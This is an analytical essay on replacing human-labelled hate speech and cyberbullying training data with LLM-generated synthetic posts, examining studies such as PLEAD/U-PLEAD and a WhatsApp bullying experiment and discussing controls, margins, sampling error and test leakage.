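1. Vicuna-30B, an open model, drafted a post for each tree. Its prompt listed the phrases to include and the role of each, along with a few example posts of similar structure from PLEAD. It also told the model not to begin with the target, so that a classifier could not learn to find targets by their position.
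2. GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote the draft under the same instructions, to make it more fluent and restore missing phrases.
3. If a phrase was still missing, GPT-3.5-Turbo revised the post again and marked where each phrase stood. The researchers accepted a reworded phrase only if it fell in the same cluster as the original.
4. They discarded the trees for which repeated attempts failed, which left 364,261 posts.

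The posts are often odd because the grammar joins phrases that nobody would naturally put together. Calabrese and colleagues included implausible posts on purpose, since keeping only the plausible ones would bring back the correlations they were trying to remove.

The expert who checked 800 posts from TARGET, the test benchmark, found the slot labels, which mark phrases, entirely correct in 92% of them and the intent label, which covers the whole post, correct in 76%. In 29% of cases, GPT-3.5-Turbo had tried to turn a hateful post into a harmless one. The two models wrote TARGET with only one round of revision, but if U-PLEAD is similar, its slot labels are considerably more reliable than its intent labels, because a model can include every required phrase and still change what the post means.

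### The experiment and its results

Calabrese and colleagues trained two models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, on two tasks at each of the four synthetic shares (0%, 75%, 90% and 100%). In the classification task, the model reads a post and names one of the five intents. In the slot-filling task, it produces the tree, and the rule determines the intent from it. The researchers tested every model on PLEAD's roughly 350 held-out posts and averaged each score over three training runs with different random seeds.

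These are the micro F1 scores for the intent. Calabrese and colleagues report most of the changes as bounds or rounded figures, which apply to both Gemma and LLaMA:

| Synthetic share | Slot-filling models | Whole-post classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Above 75 | About 2 points higher than slot filling |
| 75% | Less than 2 points below the 0% score | 12 points below the 0% score |
| 90% | Above 70 | Lower than at 75% |
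| 100% | Nearly 30 points below the 0% score | Lower than at 90% |

The paper gives the drops in the table as percentages, but they are percentage points. Elsewhere, it describes a fall from 73.82 to 56.60 as a decrease of "over 17%", which matches the difference of 17.2 points rather than the relative decrease of 23%. A loss of 12 points from a score in the high seventies is a relative loss of about 15%.

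Slot filling also produces explanations, and their quality followed a similar pattern. One measure, production F1, compares the words in each slot with those the annotators marked. If a model and the annotators both label "are parasites" as a comparison, the model earns credit for each of the two words. With all the real data and no synthetic posts, Gemma scored 69.93 and LLaMA 68.92. A stricter measure counts only trees that match the annotation completely, and on it Gemma scored 25.67% and LLaMA 21.93%.

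If a loss of up to 2 points is acceptable, at least 75% of the human-labelled data can be replaced for slot filling. The limit is probably below 90%, because Calabrese and colleagues describe the loss there as more noticeable, although the score stays above 70. For the whole-post classifiers, the limit is below 75%, but how far below is unknown because the experiment tested no shares between 0% and 75%. Replacing 50% might have little effect, or replacing 25% might already lower the score by several points. The 2-point margin is also small for a test of this size, as it corresponds to about seven posts.

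Both models are much larger than the BERT-sized classifiers that platforms would run on every post. In 2022, Calabrese and colleagues reached only 57.17 on the same five-way task with a model built on BART, which is far smaller than Gemma or LLaMA. The 2025 result may depend on the large models' prior knowledge of language, which would help them fill slots from few examples. Slot filling also took longer to train. With Gemma, each pass through the data took about 53 minutes, compared with 12 for classification.

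Calabrese and colleagues needed to match the original score, but they mainly wanted models that cope with unfamiliar combinations of phrases. On TARGET, the 75% mixture raised micro F1 by 2.5 to 3.4 points.

### Why the whole-post classifiers lost more

A whole-post classifier learns from any feature of a post that helps to predict its label. In PLEAD, these features include group names, insults and their usual combinations. U-PLEAD was designed to make these features uninformative. The same insult appears in posts of every class, so a whole-post classifier learns little from it.

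The slot labels remain informative because a word like "kill" counts as threatening speech wherever it occurs. A slot-filling model therefore learns the same label for it from a hateful post, a harmless one and a post that rejects a threat. The rule determines whether the combination of phrases makes a post hateful, so the model does not have to learn that.

The 2022 work offers independent evidence that ordinary classifiers rely on shortcuts. Calabrese and colleagues trained RoBERTa on PLEAD five times, changing only the random seed, and tested whether it could separate hateful from non-hateful posts. The F1 scores were nearly identical, from 79.0 to 80.7. On a test called AAA (Adversarial Attacks against Abuse), which alters the test posts to mislead models that depend on surface wording, the scores ranged from 35.7 to 56.7. The share of harmless sentences with neutral group names that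 each model labelled correctly ranged from 21% to 61%. Models that scored about the same on ordinary test posts had thus learned quite different things.

If U-PLEAD removes shortcuts, replacement should raise AAA scores even as ordinary scores fall. AAA scores did rise for the whole-post classifiers, by 5.57 points for Gemma at a 75% share and by 1.72 points for LLaMA at 90%. These gains are modest but fit the explanation. The slot-filling models benefited less. Calabrese and colleagues suggest that these models became better at finding slots in disjointed text, and so more sensitive to the words that AAA inserts.

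Two other features of U-PLEAD probably hurt the classifiers as well. One is label noise. If about a quarter of the intent labels are wrong, as in the TARGET sample, a classifier trains directly on those errors, while a slot-filling model trains on phrase labels that are mostly right. The other is the balance between classes. The paper's list of tree structures makes it possible to calculate how many trees have each intent:

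| Intent | Share of PLEAD | Share of U-PLEAD trees |
|---|---|---|
| Not hateful | 25% | 68% |
| Dehumanisation | 25% | 10% |
| Threatening speech | 17% | 10% |
| Derogation | 28% | 10% |
| Support for hate crimes | 5% | 2% |

If Calabrese and colleagues drew the synthetic posts at random, about 57% of the training set was non-hateful when synthetic posts made up 75% of it, compared with 25% of the test set. A classifier trained on that mixture would label too many posts "not hateful". This would affect the slot-filling models less because they do not choose the intent. Some of the 12-point loss may therefore come from the class balance rather than the loss of shortcuts. Drawing synthetic posts in PLEAD's proportions would show how much.

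### Finding threats is easier than judging posts

Before testing the whole task, Calabrese and colleagues gave Gemma a much narrower one, which was to mark threatening speech and nothing else. They trained it either on PLEAD or on a sample of U-PLEAD of about the same size, and tested each version on both datasets. The scores are production F1:

| Training data | Tested on PLEAD | Tested on U-PLEAD |
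|---|---|---|
| PLEAD only | 73.82 | 56.60 |
| U-PLEAD only | 73.02 | 76.05 |

Here the synthetic share is 100%, and the model scored only 0.80 points below the one trained on real data, though the paper puts the drop at about 2%. The model trained on PLEAD did much worse on U-PLEAD. Its training data contained all the phrases, but it often missed threats in unfamiliar contexts.

Even the small gap on PLEAD may overstate the difference. Most of the gap came from the synthetic-trained model marking threats that the annotators had not marked, and on inspection many of these were genuine. PLEAD's annotators marked one opinion per post, so a post marked for a dehumanising comparison could also contain an unmarked threat.

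The result shows that a model can learn to recognise at least one kind of phrase from the synthetic posts. Threats are a favourable case, though, because annotators of PLEAD's hateful posts agreed more closely on the exact words of threats than on those of comparisons, derogatory opinions or expressions of support.

On the full task, training only on synthetic posts lowered the score by nearly 30 points. A model has to decide which phrases matter, which target each one belongs to, and how many opinions to report, and U-PLEAD is a poor guide to PLEAD's conventions on all three. By a count from the same list of structures, two thirds of U-PLEAD's hateful trees contain injected phrases, often six or seven, while PLEAD's contain none. A model trained only on U-PLEAD learns to expect many phrases in each post and marks far more than PLEAD's annotators did.

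Calabrese and colleagues show this with a long PLEAD post that dehumanises one group. The annotators had filled three slots, for the target, its protected characteristic and the comparison. Gemma returned a single dehumanisation tree when the synthetic share was 0%, 75% or 90%. When trained on synthetic posts alone, it returned three trees with nine slots. It marked a harmless phrase as a threat, attached the dehumanising comparison to a hate entity, and predicted derogation of another group. Many of the individual labels were defensible, but their combination and the intent were wrong. The whole-post classifier predicted the right intent at every share, so the failure here was in slot filling. This is only one post, but it is consistent with the difference between the two datasets.

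A small amount of real data corrected most of this. Cutting the synthetic share from 100% to 90% raised the slot-filling models' score by roughly 20 points or more, from nearly 30 points below the baseline to above 70. Presumably the models learned from the real trees how many opinions PLEAD's annotators mark and how they connect them, which takes far fewer examples than learning to recognise the phrases.

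### How the scoring rules treat extra trees

Models trained on U-PLEAD can return several trees for one post. Calabrese and colleagues treat a post that annotators labelled non-hateful as correctly classified only if every tree is non-hateful, and a hateful post as correctly classified if any tree has the right intent. They measure slot quality using only the tree closest to the annotation.

PLEAD records one opinion per post, so it is reasonable not to penalise a model for finding a second one that the annotators left out. But under the rule, a model can also make wrong guesses without losing credit. If the correct intent is derogation and a model returns one tree for a threat, one for dehumanisation and one for derogation, its answer counts as correct. A model trained on the mixture can make several guesses, while the baseline would normally make one because it learned from data with one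 opinion per post.

This could affect the headline result. Hateful posts make up 75% of the test set, so if extra guesses corrected the label on one hateful post in 40, micro F1 would rise by 1.9 points, about the size of the margin at stake. Extra guesses can also lower the score, because a single mistaken hateful tree is enough to misclassify a non-hateful post, and these make up the other quarter. The paper does not report scores that would separate the two effects. Whole-post classifiers give only one label per post, so the rule may also widen the gap between them and the slot-filling models.

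The closest-tree rule is even more lenient, because it does not penalise extra trees. A model that over-tags a post can score well on slot quality as long as one of its trees resembles the annotation. The model trained only on synthetic posts lost nearly 30 points on intent despite the allowance for hateful posts, so strict scoring does not explain the drop.

### What the remaining quarter contains

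Calabrese and colleagues report no control trained only on the remaining quarter of the real data, so it is unclear how much the synthetic posts contribute. Adding 10% of the real data to synthetic posts makes such a large difference that 25% alone might bring a model of this size close to the baseline. The threat experiment shows that models can learn something from synthetic posts alone, but it does not measure what those posts add to the real ones in the mixture.

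If the grammar had used phrases from PLEAD's test posts, the synthetic posts would have exposed the models to wording from the test. In a June 2025 preprint, Calabrese and colleagues wrote only that they started from the annotations in PLEAD, without saying which part of the dataset they used. In the published version, they specify the training set. They also report that the training data of a model trained on PLEAD included every threat in the U-PLEAD test sample, as one would expect if the threats came from the training posts. Direct leakage therefore looks unlikely, but the evidence rests on those two remarks, because the published description of the grammar and of the example posts in the prompts still refers simply to PLEAD.

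The 2025 paper does not explain whether the quarter of the real data that remained was a quarter of the posts or a quarter of the trees. Each PLEAD post has about three trees, one from each annotator. The paper counts instances by tree when it describes PLEAD, which suggests that the mixtures were counted the same way. The code repository, Calabrese, Ross and Lapata's *PLEAD*, also has a separate entry for each annotator's reading of a post. The released dataset, *PLEAD* by agostina3 on the sharing site Hugging Face, has about 8,840 training rows, although 80% of 3,535 posts is only about 2,830. The rows beyond three per post probably come from posts with several targets, which the 2022 procedure splits into one example per target.

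The two choices leave quite different amounts of real text. If the researchers drew trees at random, a post would disappear from the training set only when all three of its trees were left out. At a 75% synthetic share, the chance of that is 0.75³, or 42%, so about 58% of the posts would still be represented. The table gives this calculation, which assumes exactly three trees per post, for both mixed training sets:

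| Synthetic share | Real posts represented if drawn by tree | Real posts represented if drawn by post |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 58% (about 1,640) | 25% (about 710) |
| 90% | 27% (about 770) | 10% (about 280) |

For a whole-post classifier, the three trees of a post are nearly redundant because they share the same text and intent. If the real data was drawn by tree, the classifier would have kept more than half of its distinct real examples and still lost 12 points. For slot filling, the trees differ in the words that each annotator marked, but one tree is usually enough for a model to learn what kind of opinion the post contains. Posts that dropped out of the training set entirely would still have contributed through their marked phrases, which went into the grammar.

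When the training set is counted by tree, its size can also stay fixed while the number of different texts grows. The original set has about 2,830 different texts, each repeated about three times with different annotations. If 75% of the examples were synthetic, a set of 8,840 would contain about 6,630 synthetic texts, most of them probably different, and between 710 and 1,640 different real ones. The total would be between 7,300 and 8,300 different texts, nearly three times as many as in the original set. A slot-filling model could gain from that variety even if each synthetic post were less useful for training than a real one.

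## How should a replaceable share be measured?

The 75% replacement on PLEAD was tested without a real-only control. Kazemi and colleagues ran one on cyberbullying messages, and it changes how their main result should be interpreted.

### Mixtures and controls

Let M(s) be the score at synthetic share s, so M(0) is the all-real baseline. Let R(s) be the score of the real-only control, which is trained on the remaining (1 − s)N real posts. The replaceable share is the largest s at which M(0) − M(s) stays within the margin.

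The control makes it possible to split the loss from replacement into two parts:

M(0) − M(s) = [M(0) − R(s)] − [M(s) − R(s)]

Here M(0) − R(s) is the loss from deleting real posts, and M(s) − R(s) is the amount that the synthetic posts recover. The net loss on the left can be small because the synthetic posts recover a lot, or because deleting the real posts did little harm. In the second case, a team could delete the posts, generate nothing, and get a classifier that performs about as well.

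### The WhatsApp experiment

In the February 2025 version of their study, Kazemi and colleagues replaced the messages that school pupils had written while role-playing bullying on WhatsApp. They raised the synthetic share in steps of ten percentage points and used messages from Llama 3, GPT-4 or Grok-2. At each step they trained BERT with ten random seeds to label messages as harmful or harmless, and they also trained it on the remaining real messages alone. The scores are accuracy on 439 real test messages, in percent, and the last three columns are in percentage points:

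| Synthetic share | Mixture, M(s) | Real-only control, R(s) | Loss from deletion | Won back by synthetic messages | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.9 | 80.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 79.8 with each generator | 80.4 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 76.2 to 77.6 | 75.3 | 5.6 | 0.9 to 2.3 | 3.3 to 4.7 |

If no loss is acceptable, the replaceable share is 20%. It rises to 50% with a margin of about one point, and to 60% with a margin of two points for two of the three generators. The 50% mixtures lost 1.1 points, so a margin of exactly 1.0 would exclude them, although the extra 0.1 points corresponds to less than half a test message.

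Kazemi and colleagues put the threshold at 50%, but the control suggests that this figure mostly reflects a surplus of real data. Half of the real messages, with nothing added, scored 80.4%, higher than the same half topped up with synthetic messages from any of the three models. The 0.6-point difference is fewer than three test messages, so it does not show that the synthetic messages did harm, but there is no sign that they helped. With a one-point margin, a team could delete half of its real messages, but replacing that half with synthetic ones would exceed the margin.

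At 80% replacement, the synthetic messages did help. Cutting the real data to a fifth lowered the score by 5.6 points, and adding the synthetic messages recovered between 16% and 41% of that loss, depending on the generator. The gain can also be measured by how many real messages would have produced it. The control scores 75.3% with a fifth of the real messages and 80.4% with half of them. On a straight line between those points, the mixtures match a control trained on 25% to 34% of the real messages. The synthetic messages, which made up 80% of the training set, were therefore worth 5% to 14% of it in real ones, so each was worth between a fifteenth and a sixth of a real message. Scores usually rise fast at first and then level off, in which case the straight line overstates the value of the synthetic messages.

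This control is fair because the models did not see the pupils' messages. If the synthetic posts were paraphrases of those messages, the mixture would still contain information from the deleted posts but the control would not, so M(s) − R(s) would measure how well the synthetic posts preserve that information.

### Choosing the margin

A two-point margin allows a larger relative loss on some datasets than on others. Of the 439 WhatsApp test messages, 306 (69.7%) are harmless, so always answering "harmless" scores 69.7%, the majority-class baseline. BERT trained on all the real messages scores 11.2 points above this baseline, so losing two points would remove 18% of its advantage. In PLEAD, the largest of the five classes makes up 28% of the posts and the models score above 75, so two points are about 4% of their advantage over the baseline.

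By this measure, the 80% mixtures in the WhatsApp experiment lost 29% to 42% of what BERT had learned from the real messages, although a drop from 80.9% to 77.6% looks small.

The margin should be set before anyone sees the scores. Otherwise it is easy to choose the value that makes the result look best, since the WhatsApp scores give a replaceable share of 20%, 50% or 60% depending on the margin. Taking the largest share that passes also adds bias. Ten steps and three generators produce thirty mixtures, so a large share can pass by chance even though a smaller one has failed. A stricter rule would accept a share only if every smaller share also passes.

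### Accuracy can hide a useless classifier

When BERT trained only on GPT-4's messages, its accuracy was 69.7%, the same as if it had labelled every message "harmless". Presumably it had learned to do just that, since only 6.6% of GPT-4's messages carried a harmful label, so it probably caught no bullying at all. The drop in accuracy from 80.9% to 69.7% makes the loss look much smaller than that.

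Even well above the majority baseline, accuracy leaves a lot open. The table shows three imaginary classifiers on the 439 test messages, of which 133 are harmful:

| | Always "harmless" | Rarely flags | Often flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 0 of 133 | 63 of 133 | 114 of 133 |
| Harmless messages wrongly flagged | 0 of 306 | 19 of 306 | 70 of 306 |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 79.7% | 79.7% |
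| Macro F1 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The two right-hand classifiers make 89 mistakes each, but one misses more than half of the bullying, while the other catches 86% of it and raises more false alarms. Their macro F1 scores differ by five points.

At 50% replacement, the mixtures from all three generators scored 79.8% accuracy, but the three classifiers probably erred in different directions, because Grok-2's messages were ten times as likely as GPT-4's to be labelled harmful. A school choosing between the classifiers would need to know which one misses more bullying. The replaceable share could also differ under macro F1 or recall on harmful messages. For a moderation tool, it makes sense to state a margin for each of those two scores, because a classifier can maintain its accuracy by flagging fewer messages.

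Kazemi and colleagues also had GPT label the test messages itself, without BERT or a training set, and it scored 83.1%, 2.2 points higher than BERT trained on all the real messages. A replacement experiment should always include this comparison, since a team that can afford to run the large model on every message has no need to replace training data. The result also suggests that GPT-4 could recognise bullying well enough, and that the problem was in the synthetic messages it wrote.

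In the conference version of September 2025, Kazemi and colleagues report 81.5% for a classifier trained on authentic data, 79.1% for one trained on real messages with machine labels, and 75.8% for one trained on synthetic data. They describe the synthetic result as close to the authentic one. But if the test messages are the same 439, the classifier trained on synthetic data kept about half of the authentic-data classifier's advantage over always answering "harmless" (6.1 of 11.8 points), and the one trained on machine labels kept about four fifths.

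### Sampling error

A classifier's score depends partly on which posts are sampled for the test set. If a classifier has accuracy p on n independent test posts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% range extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. For 439 messages and an accuracy of 80.9%, this gives ±3.7 points. For PLEAD's test set of roughly 354 posts, it gives ±4.5 points at a score of 75. The measured losses, 1.1 points in the WhatsApp experiment and less than 2 on PLEAD, are well inside these ranges.

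Scores for rare classes are less precise. Recall on harmful messages is calculated from only the 133 harmful ones, so a recall of 60% has a margin of error of about ±8 points.

Training more classifiers with different seeds does not solve the problem, because every classifier is tested on the same messages. Averaging over seeds evens out luck in training, such as the order of the examples, but if the 439 messages happen to include more hard cases than usual, all ten classifiers will tend to get them wrong. Suppose every run gets the same 70% of the messages right and the same 10% wrong, and gets each of the remaining 20% right half the time. The average accuracy is 80%, with a sampling error of ±3.7 points for a single run and ±3.1 for the average of infinitely many runs. Only more test messages can reduce the error further.

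Researchers disagree about whether the training seed or the sampling of test items adds more noise to a model's score. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a language model with the same data and settings, changing only the seed. On a 1,000-item benchmark, the spread between runs was roughly twice the ±3.4 points expected from sampling the items. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reaches a nearly opposite conclusion for image classifiers. Some pairs of seeds differed by more than a point in test accuracy, but the paper attributes this to the limited size of the test set and finds almost no real difference in quality between the networks.

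For hate speech, the spread of 1.7 points among the five RoBERTa models trained on PLEAD in 2022 is smaller than the test set's sampling error, which supports the second view for in-domain scores. The models that Calabrese and colleagues used in 2025 have another source of noise. They generate one answer per post by random sampling at a temperature of 0.8 (a setting that controls how random the choice of words is), so the same trained model can label a post differently on two attempts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends sampling several answers per question and averaging them for evaluations generally, and doing so for each post here would reduce this noise with little extra computation.

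### Paired comparisons

The ±3.7 points apply to one classifier's score. A replaceable share depends on the difference between two scores, and both classifiers take the same test. If a message is hard for both, it lowers both scores and leaves the difference alone. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends such paired comparisons because they make an analysis more precise without any new data. For classifiers A and B, the variance of the difference is

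Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

When the two classifiers tend to be right and wrong on the same posts, the covariance is large and most of the noise cancels.

McNemar's test is the standard test for comparing two classifiers on the same posts. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) applies it to common language benchmarks. The test ignores every post that both classifiers get right or both get wrong. If b is the number of posts that only the baseline gets right and c is the number that only the mixture gets right, the test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c). A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level.

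Imagine that one baseline run and one run of a 50% mixture differ on 43 of the 439 messages, with b = 24 and c = 19. The mixture has lost five messages, or 1.1 points. The statistic is 25/43 ≈ 0.58, nowhere near significance. The error on the difference is ±2.9 points, compared with ±5.3 if each classifier had taken its own test of 439 messages. Pairing helps a great deal, but the net loss would have to reach 13 messages, or about 3 points, before the test registered it. (The figure of 43 is an assumption. The more often the two classifiers agree, the smaller the loss that the test can pick up.)

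Card and colleagues found that test sets across the field are often too small to reliably detect the improvements that papers claim. They calculated the smallest improvement that each benchmark had an 80% chance of detecting. For MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing and has 1,725 test items, it was 1.62 points, while papers claimed an average improvement of 0.63. They estimated that only 46% of the published comparisons they examined had adequate power.

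Low power favours the synthetic posts in a replacement experiment, because the researchers hope to find no loss and a small test set usually fails to detect moderate losses. To support a claim that a share is replaceable, the experiment therefore has to rule out a loss larger than the margin. In the imaginary comparison above, the one-sided 95% limit on the loss is about 3.6 points. The data would then support the claim that replacing half loses at most 3.6 points, which is much weaker than the claim that it loses one point.

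Even a mixture with no true loss would fail this test at a two-point margin, because the limit would still be 2.5 points. If the two classifiers disagree on about a tenth of the posts and the true loss is zero, a test set needs about 1,500 posts for an 80% chance of passing with a two-point margin, and about 6,000 with a one-point margin. At the 8 cents per comment that Hakimi and colleagues paid, 6,000 labels would cost about $500. For the team that wants to replace 3,000 of its 4,000 training posts, showing that the swap loses less than a point would take twice as many human labels as the swap could save, but the test set would remain useful for later comparisons.

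*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test that uses paired comparisons and fixes in advance the bounds within which two systems count as equivalent. It also includes a null test, which compares two samples of the same model to see how large a difference arises by chance. A replacement experiment could do the same by training the all-real baseline in two separate batches of seeds and comparing them. Any equivalence margin smaller than the gap between the two batches would be meaningless.

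All these formulas assume that test posts are independent, but messages from one conversation are not. They share speakers, a topic and often a running joke, so a classifier that misreads the conversation will get several of them wrong together, and the true sampling error is larger than the formula gives. The standard remedy is to resample whole conversations from the test set many times, recompute the score each time and look at the spread. This also works for macro F1, which has no formula as simple as accuracy's. PLEAD needs similar care, because it contains posts that differ by only a few words.

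### Class balance after replacement

Replacing posts changes the mix of labels along with the texts, unless the researchers prevent it. In the real WhatsApp messages 29.5% are harmful. If the synthetic messages are a random draw from each generator's output, the mixtures contain these shares of harmful messages:

| Generator | Its own messages | 50% mixture | 80% mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7% | 18% | 11% |
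| Llama 3 | 17% | 23% | 20% |
| Grok-2 | 65% | 47% | 58% |

About one in nine messages in the 80% GPT-4 mixture is harmful, compared with more than one in two in the Grok-2 mixture. Any difference between the scores of classifiers trained on them could come from the quality of the writing or from the class balance.

One way to separate the two is upsampling, which repeats examples of the rarer class until the classes are equally common in training. Kazemi and colleagues ran their experiment with and without it, and the comparison at 50% reversed. With upsampling, the mixtures scored 78.4% to 79.0% and the real half alone scored 77.6%, so the synthetic messages added 0.8 to 1.4 points. Without upsampling, they had lowered the score by 0.6 points.

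This may be because upsampling the real half shows BERT the same few harmful messages repeatedly, while a mixture can supply different ones. But both differences are small enough to be noise, and whether the synthetic posts help or hurt depends on a training setting, so the results are weak evidence either way. The fairest comparison lets the baseline, the mixture and the control each use whichever setting works best for it on validation data. If the control has to use a setting chosen for the mixture, the synthetic posts will tend to look useful.

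Alternatively, researchers can draw the synthetic posts in the same class proportions as the real ones, so that a swap changes only the texts. For GPT-4's messages, this would mean discarding 78% of the output, almost all of it harmless, to raise the harmful share to 29.5%. Generating text is cheap enough to allow this, but a small pool of harmful messages limits how many different ones the mixture can contain.

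Differences in training length can also inflate M(s) − R(s). If every classifier passes through its data the same number of times, a control with a fifth of the posts gets a fifth of the training steps and may score badly because it has trained too little. Training each classifier until its validation score stops improving avoids this.

### Real or synthetic validation data

Validation data are the posts developers use to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. Most experiments take them from the human-labelled dataset but don't count them when calculating the synthetic share, even though people had to label them.

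Counting validation posts as well as training posts lowers the synthetic share considerably in PLEAD, which has about 2,830 training posts and 354 validation posts. Replacing 90% of the training posts with synthetic ones leaves about 283 real ones, fewer than the validation set contains. Across both sets, 637 of 3,184 posts are then real, so the synthetic share is 80%. In the same way, a 75% share falls to 67%. Calabrese and colleagues trained their classifiers for up to 25 passes through the data and their slot-filling models for up to 15, and they probably used the real validation set to decide when to stop.

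Validating on synthetic posts would make the saving genuine, but developers would then stop training when the classifier is best at synthetic posts, which may be too early or too late for real ones. They would also have no warning of a collapse like that of the classifier trained on GPT-4's messages. A classifier that always answered "harmless" would have scored about 93% if validated on GPT-4's output.

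A reasonable compromise is to keep a small validation set of real posts and count it as human-labelled data. The real-only control should use the same set or, better, be allowed to train on those posts too, since a team without synthetic posts could do so.

### Test sets that contain synthetic posts

The replaceable share concerns performance on real posts, so the test set must contain only posts that people wrote and labelled. Synthetic posts can easily end up in the test set when researchers add them to a dataset before splitting it into training and test parts.

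*Synthetic Data Generation Using LLMs for Hate Speech Detection in Political Posts* (Koshy, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest gains in the literature. Three annotators labelled 6,499 tweets from the 2024 US election as hate, offensive or normal, and only 314 were hate. GPT-3.5-Turbo then wrote 1,600 hateful tweets on 15 election topics. Removing near-duplicates left 1,178, of which 807 were kept after two annotators checked them. The researchers trained three BERT-type classifiers on the original data with and without these tweets. Adding them raised the best F1 score on the hate class from 0.67 to 0.88.

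This is augmentation, so it doesn't directly test replacement, and the annotators read more synthetic tweets than there were real hateful ones. More seriously, the paper reports an 80/20 split between training and test data but doesn't specify whether the test data contained only real tweets. If the researchers split the enlarged dataset at random, the test set had about 63 real hateful tweets and 161 synthetic ones.

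It is possible to work out what such a test set would show if the synthetic data had taught the classifiers nothing about real tweets. Assume that each classifier catches the same fraction of real hateful tweets as before, wrongly flags the same number of other tweets, and recognises every synthetic one. The last assumption is plausible, since the synthetic tweets all come from one model with similar prompts. The table gives the F1 scores on the hate class:

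| Classifier | Original data | Enlarged data, as reported | Enlarged data, if nothing improved on real tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, already trained on HateXplain | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| RoBERTa, trained on tweets | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| RoBERTa, trained on tweets up to December 2021 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The match is close enough that the reported gains could have occurred without any improvement on real tweets. This does not prove that the test set mixed real and synthetic tweets, because better performance on real tweets could also produce these scores. But a mixed test set would also explain why three classifiers that started 21 points apart finished within 2 points of each other, since about 72% of the hateful test tweets would have been synthetic and equally easy for all three. If the test set was entirely real, it contained only about 63 hateful tweets, so the recall of 0.67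 has a sampling error of about ±12 points.

### Overlap between training and test posts

A human-only test set can still leak into training through the synthetic posts. Koshy and colleagues put five to ten real hateful tweets for each topic into the prompts and do not report excluding tweets later used as test data, so the training data could contain synthetic tweets modelled on test tweets. They limited this risk by deleting any synthetic tweet whose similarity to its examples was above 0.75, on a scale where 1 is identical in meaning. Tweets below that threshold can still share a target, a phrase or a line of argument with the original.

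Filtering can also leak test information into the training data. Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz chose their filtering classifier by its score on the test set, so the test labels helped determine which synthetic posts they kept. Choosing among five classifiers this way probably had a small effect, but using validation data would have been just as easy.

To prevent both kinds of leak, researchers can split the real data before they generate anything and use only the training part for prompts, for training generators and filters, and for extracting phrases. They also have to keep related posts on the same side of the split. If half of a WhatsApp conversation is in the training set and half in the test set, a classifier can learn who the victim is and score well without learning to recognise bullying. This favours the real posts, because a synthetic conversation never contains the other half of a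 test conversation, and would make the replaceable share look smaller than it is.

If the test posts come from a public dataset, the language model that generates the synthetic posts may have been pretrained on them, with or without their labels, and may reproduce some of their wording. No train-test split can fix this. The best protection is a test set of posts written after the model's training cutoff and labelled under the same definition as the training posts. These newer posts can differ in topic and slang from the older ones, so the all-real baseline also has to be tested on them.

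## What happens when all the training posts are synthetic?

When all the training posts are synthetic, no real posts remain to train a real-only control. The all-synthetic classifier is instead compared with one trained on all the real posts, and the lowest meaningful score is that of a classifier that gives every post the same label. On held-out real posts from the same dataset, all-synthetic classifiers have scored anywhere from that minimum to as high as classifiers trained on real posts.

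Some synthetic corpora cannot be tested this way. PersonaHate, from Zhang and colleagues, is not a substitute for any particular real dataset, so it has no in-domain baseline for comparison.

### Paraphrasing a whole dataset

Casula and colleagues trained RoBERTa Large, a bigger version of RoBERTa, on the real posts in Measuring Hate Speech and on each model's paraphrases of them. They trained it five times on each set and tested it on 3,524 real posts. These are the average scores:

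| Training data | Posts | Hateful share | Macro F1 | F1, hateful class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real posts | 30,132 | 26% | 0.811 | 0.718 |
| Llama-2 paraphrases | 28,289 | 26% | 0.769 | 0.680 |
| Mistral paraphrases | 29,344 | 26% | 0.772 | 0.686 |
| Mixtral paraphrases | 29,351 | 26% | 0.754 | 0.670 |
| Llama-2, after classifier filtering | 20,187 | 2% | 0.805 | 0.715 |
| Mistral, after classifier filtering | 22,483 | 4% | 0.808 | 0.716 |
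| Mixtral, after classifier filtering | 22,370 | 3% | 0.802 | 0.706 |

The unfiltered paraphrases lowered macro F1 by 3.9 to 5.7 points, and the filtered ones lowered it by 0.3 to 0.9 points. Sampling error on accuracy is about ±1.2 points for a test set of this size, so the unfiltered loss is real, but the filtered one may be noise. Two smaller classifiers, RoBERTa Base and DeBERTa, showed the same pattern.

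The paper does not report precision and recall, but they can be worked out from the two F1 scores. Let TP be the number of hateful posts the classifier catches, TN the number of other posts it leaves alone, and E its total number of errors. Then

F1 (hateful) = 2TP / (2TP + E) and F1 (not hateful) = 2TN / (2TN + E)

and TP + TN + E is the size of the test set. These three equations give TP, TN and E. If 26% of the test posts are hateful, as in the whole corpus, the missed posts and the false alarms follow:

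| Training data | Share of hateful posts caught | Share of flagged posts that are hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Real posts | 71% | 73% |
| Unfiltered paraphrases | 81% to 86% | 55% to 58% |
| Filtered paraphrases | 71% to 75% | 68% to 71% |

The classifiers trained on unfiltered paraphrases caught more of the hate, but their false alarms rose from about 240 to between 525 and 640. The softened paraphrases that were still labelled "hateful" could explain this increase, because a classifier trained on them learns to flag mild text. A platform might accept the extra false alarms if a moderator reviews every flagged post, but not if it deletes flagged posts automatically.

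The result for the filtered paraphrases is harder to explain. Only about 400 posts in the Llama-2 set (2%) are hateful, compared with about 7,700 in the real training set. A classifier trained on such a small share of hateful posts usually learns that hate is rare and flags very little, but this one caught 75% of the hateful test posts, slightly more than the classifier trained on real data.

Casula and colleagues call this result surprising. They suggest that the filter, a classifier trained on the original posts, had overfitted to them and rejected any paraphrase that differed too much. The remaining paraphrases would then be the ones most like the corpus, which helps on a test drawn from the same corpus. This would explain why filtering helps in-domain, but not how 400 hateful examples could be as effective as 7,700.

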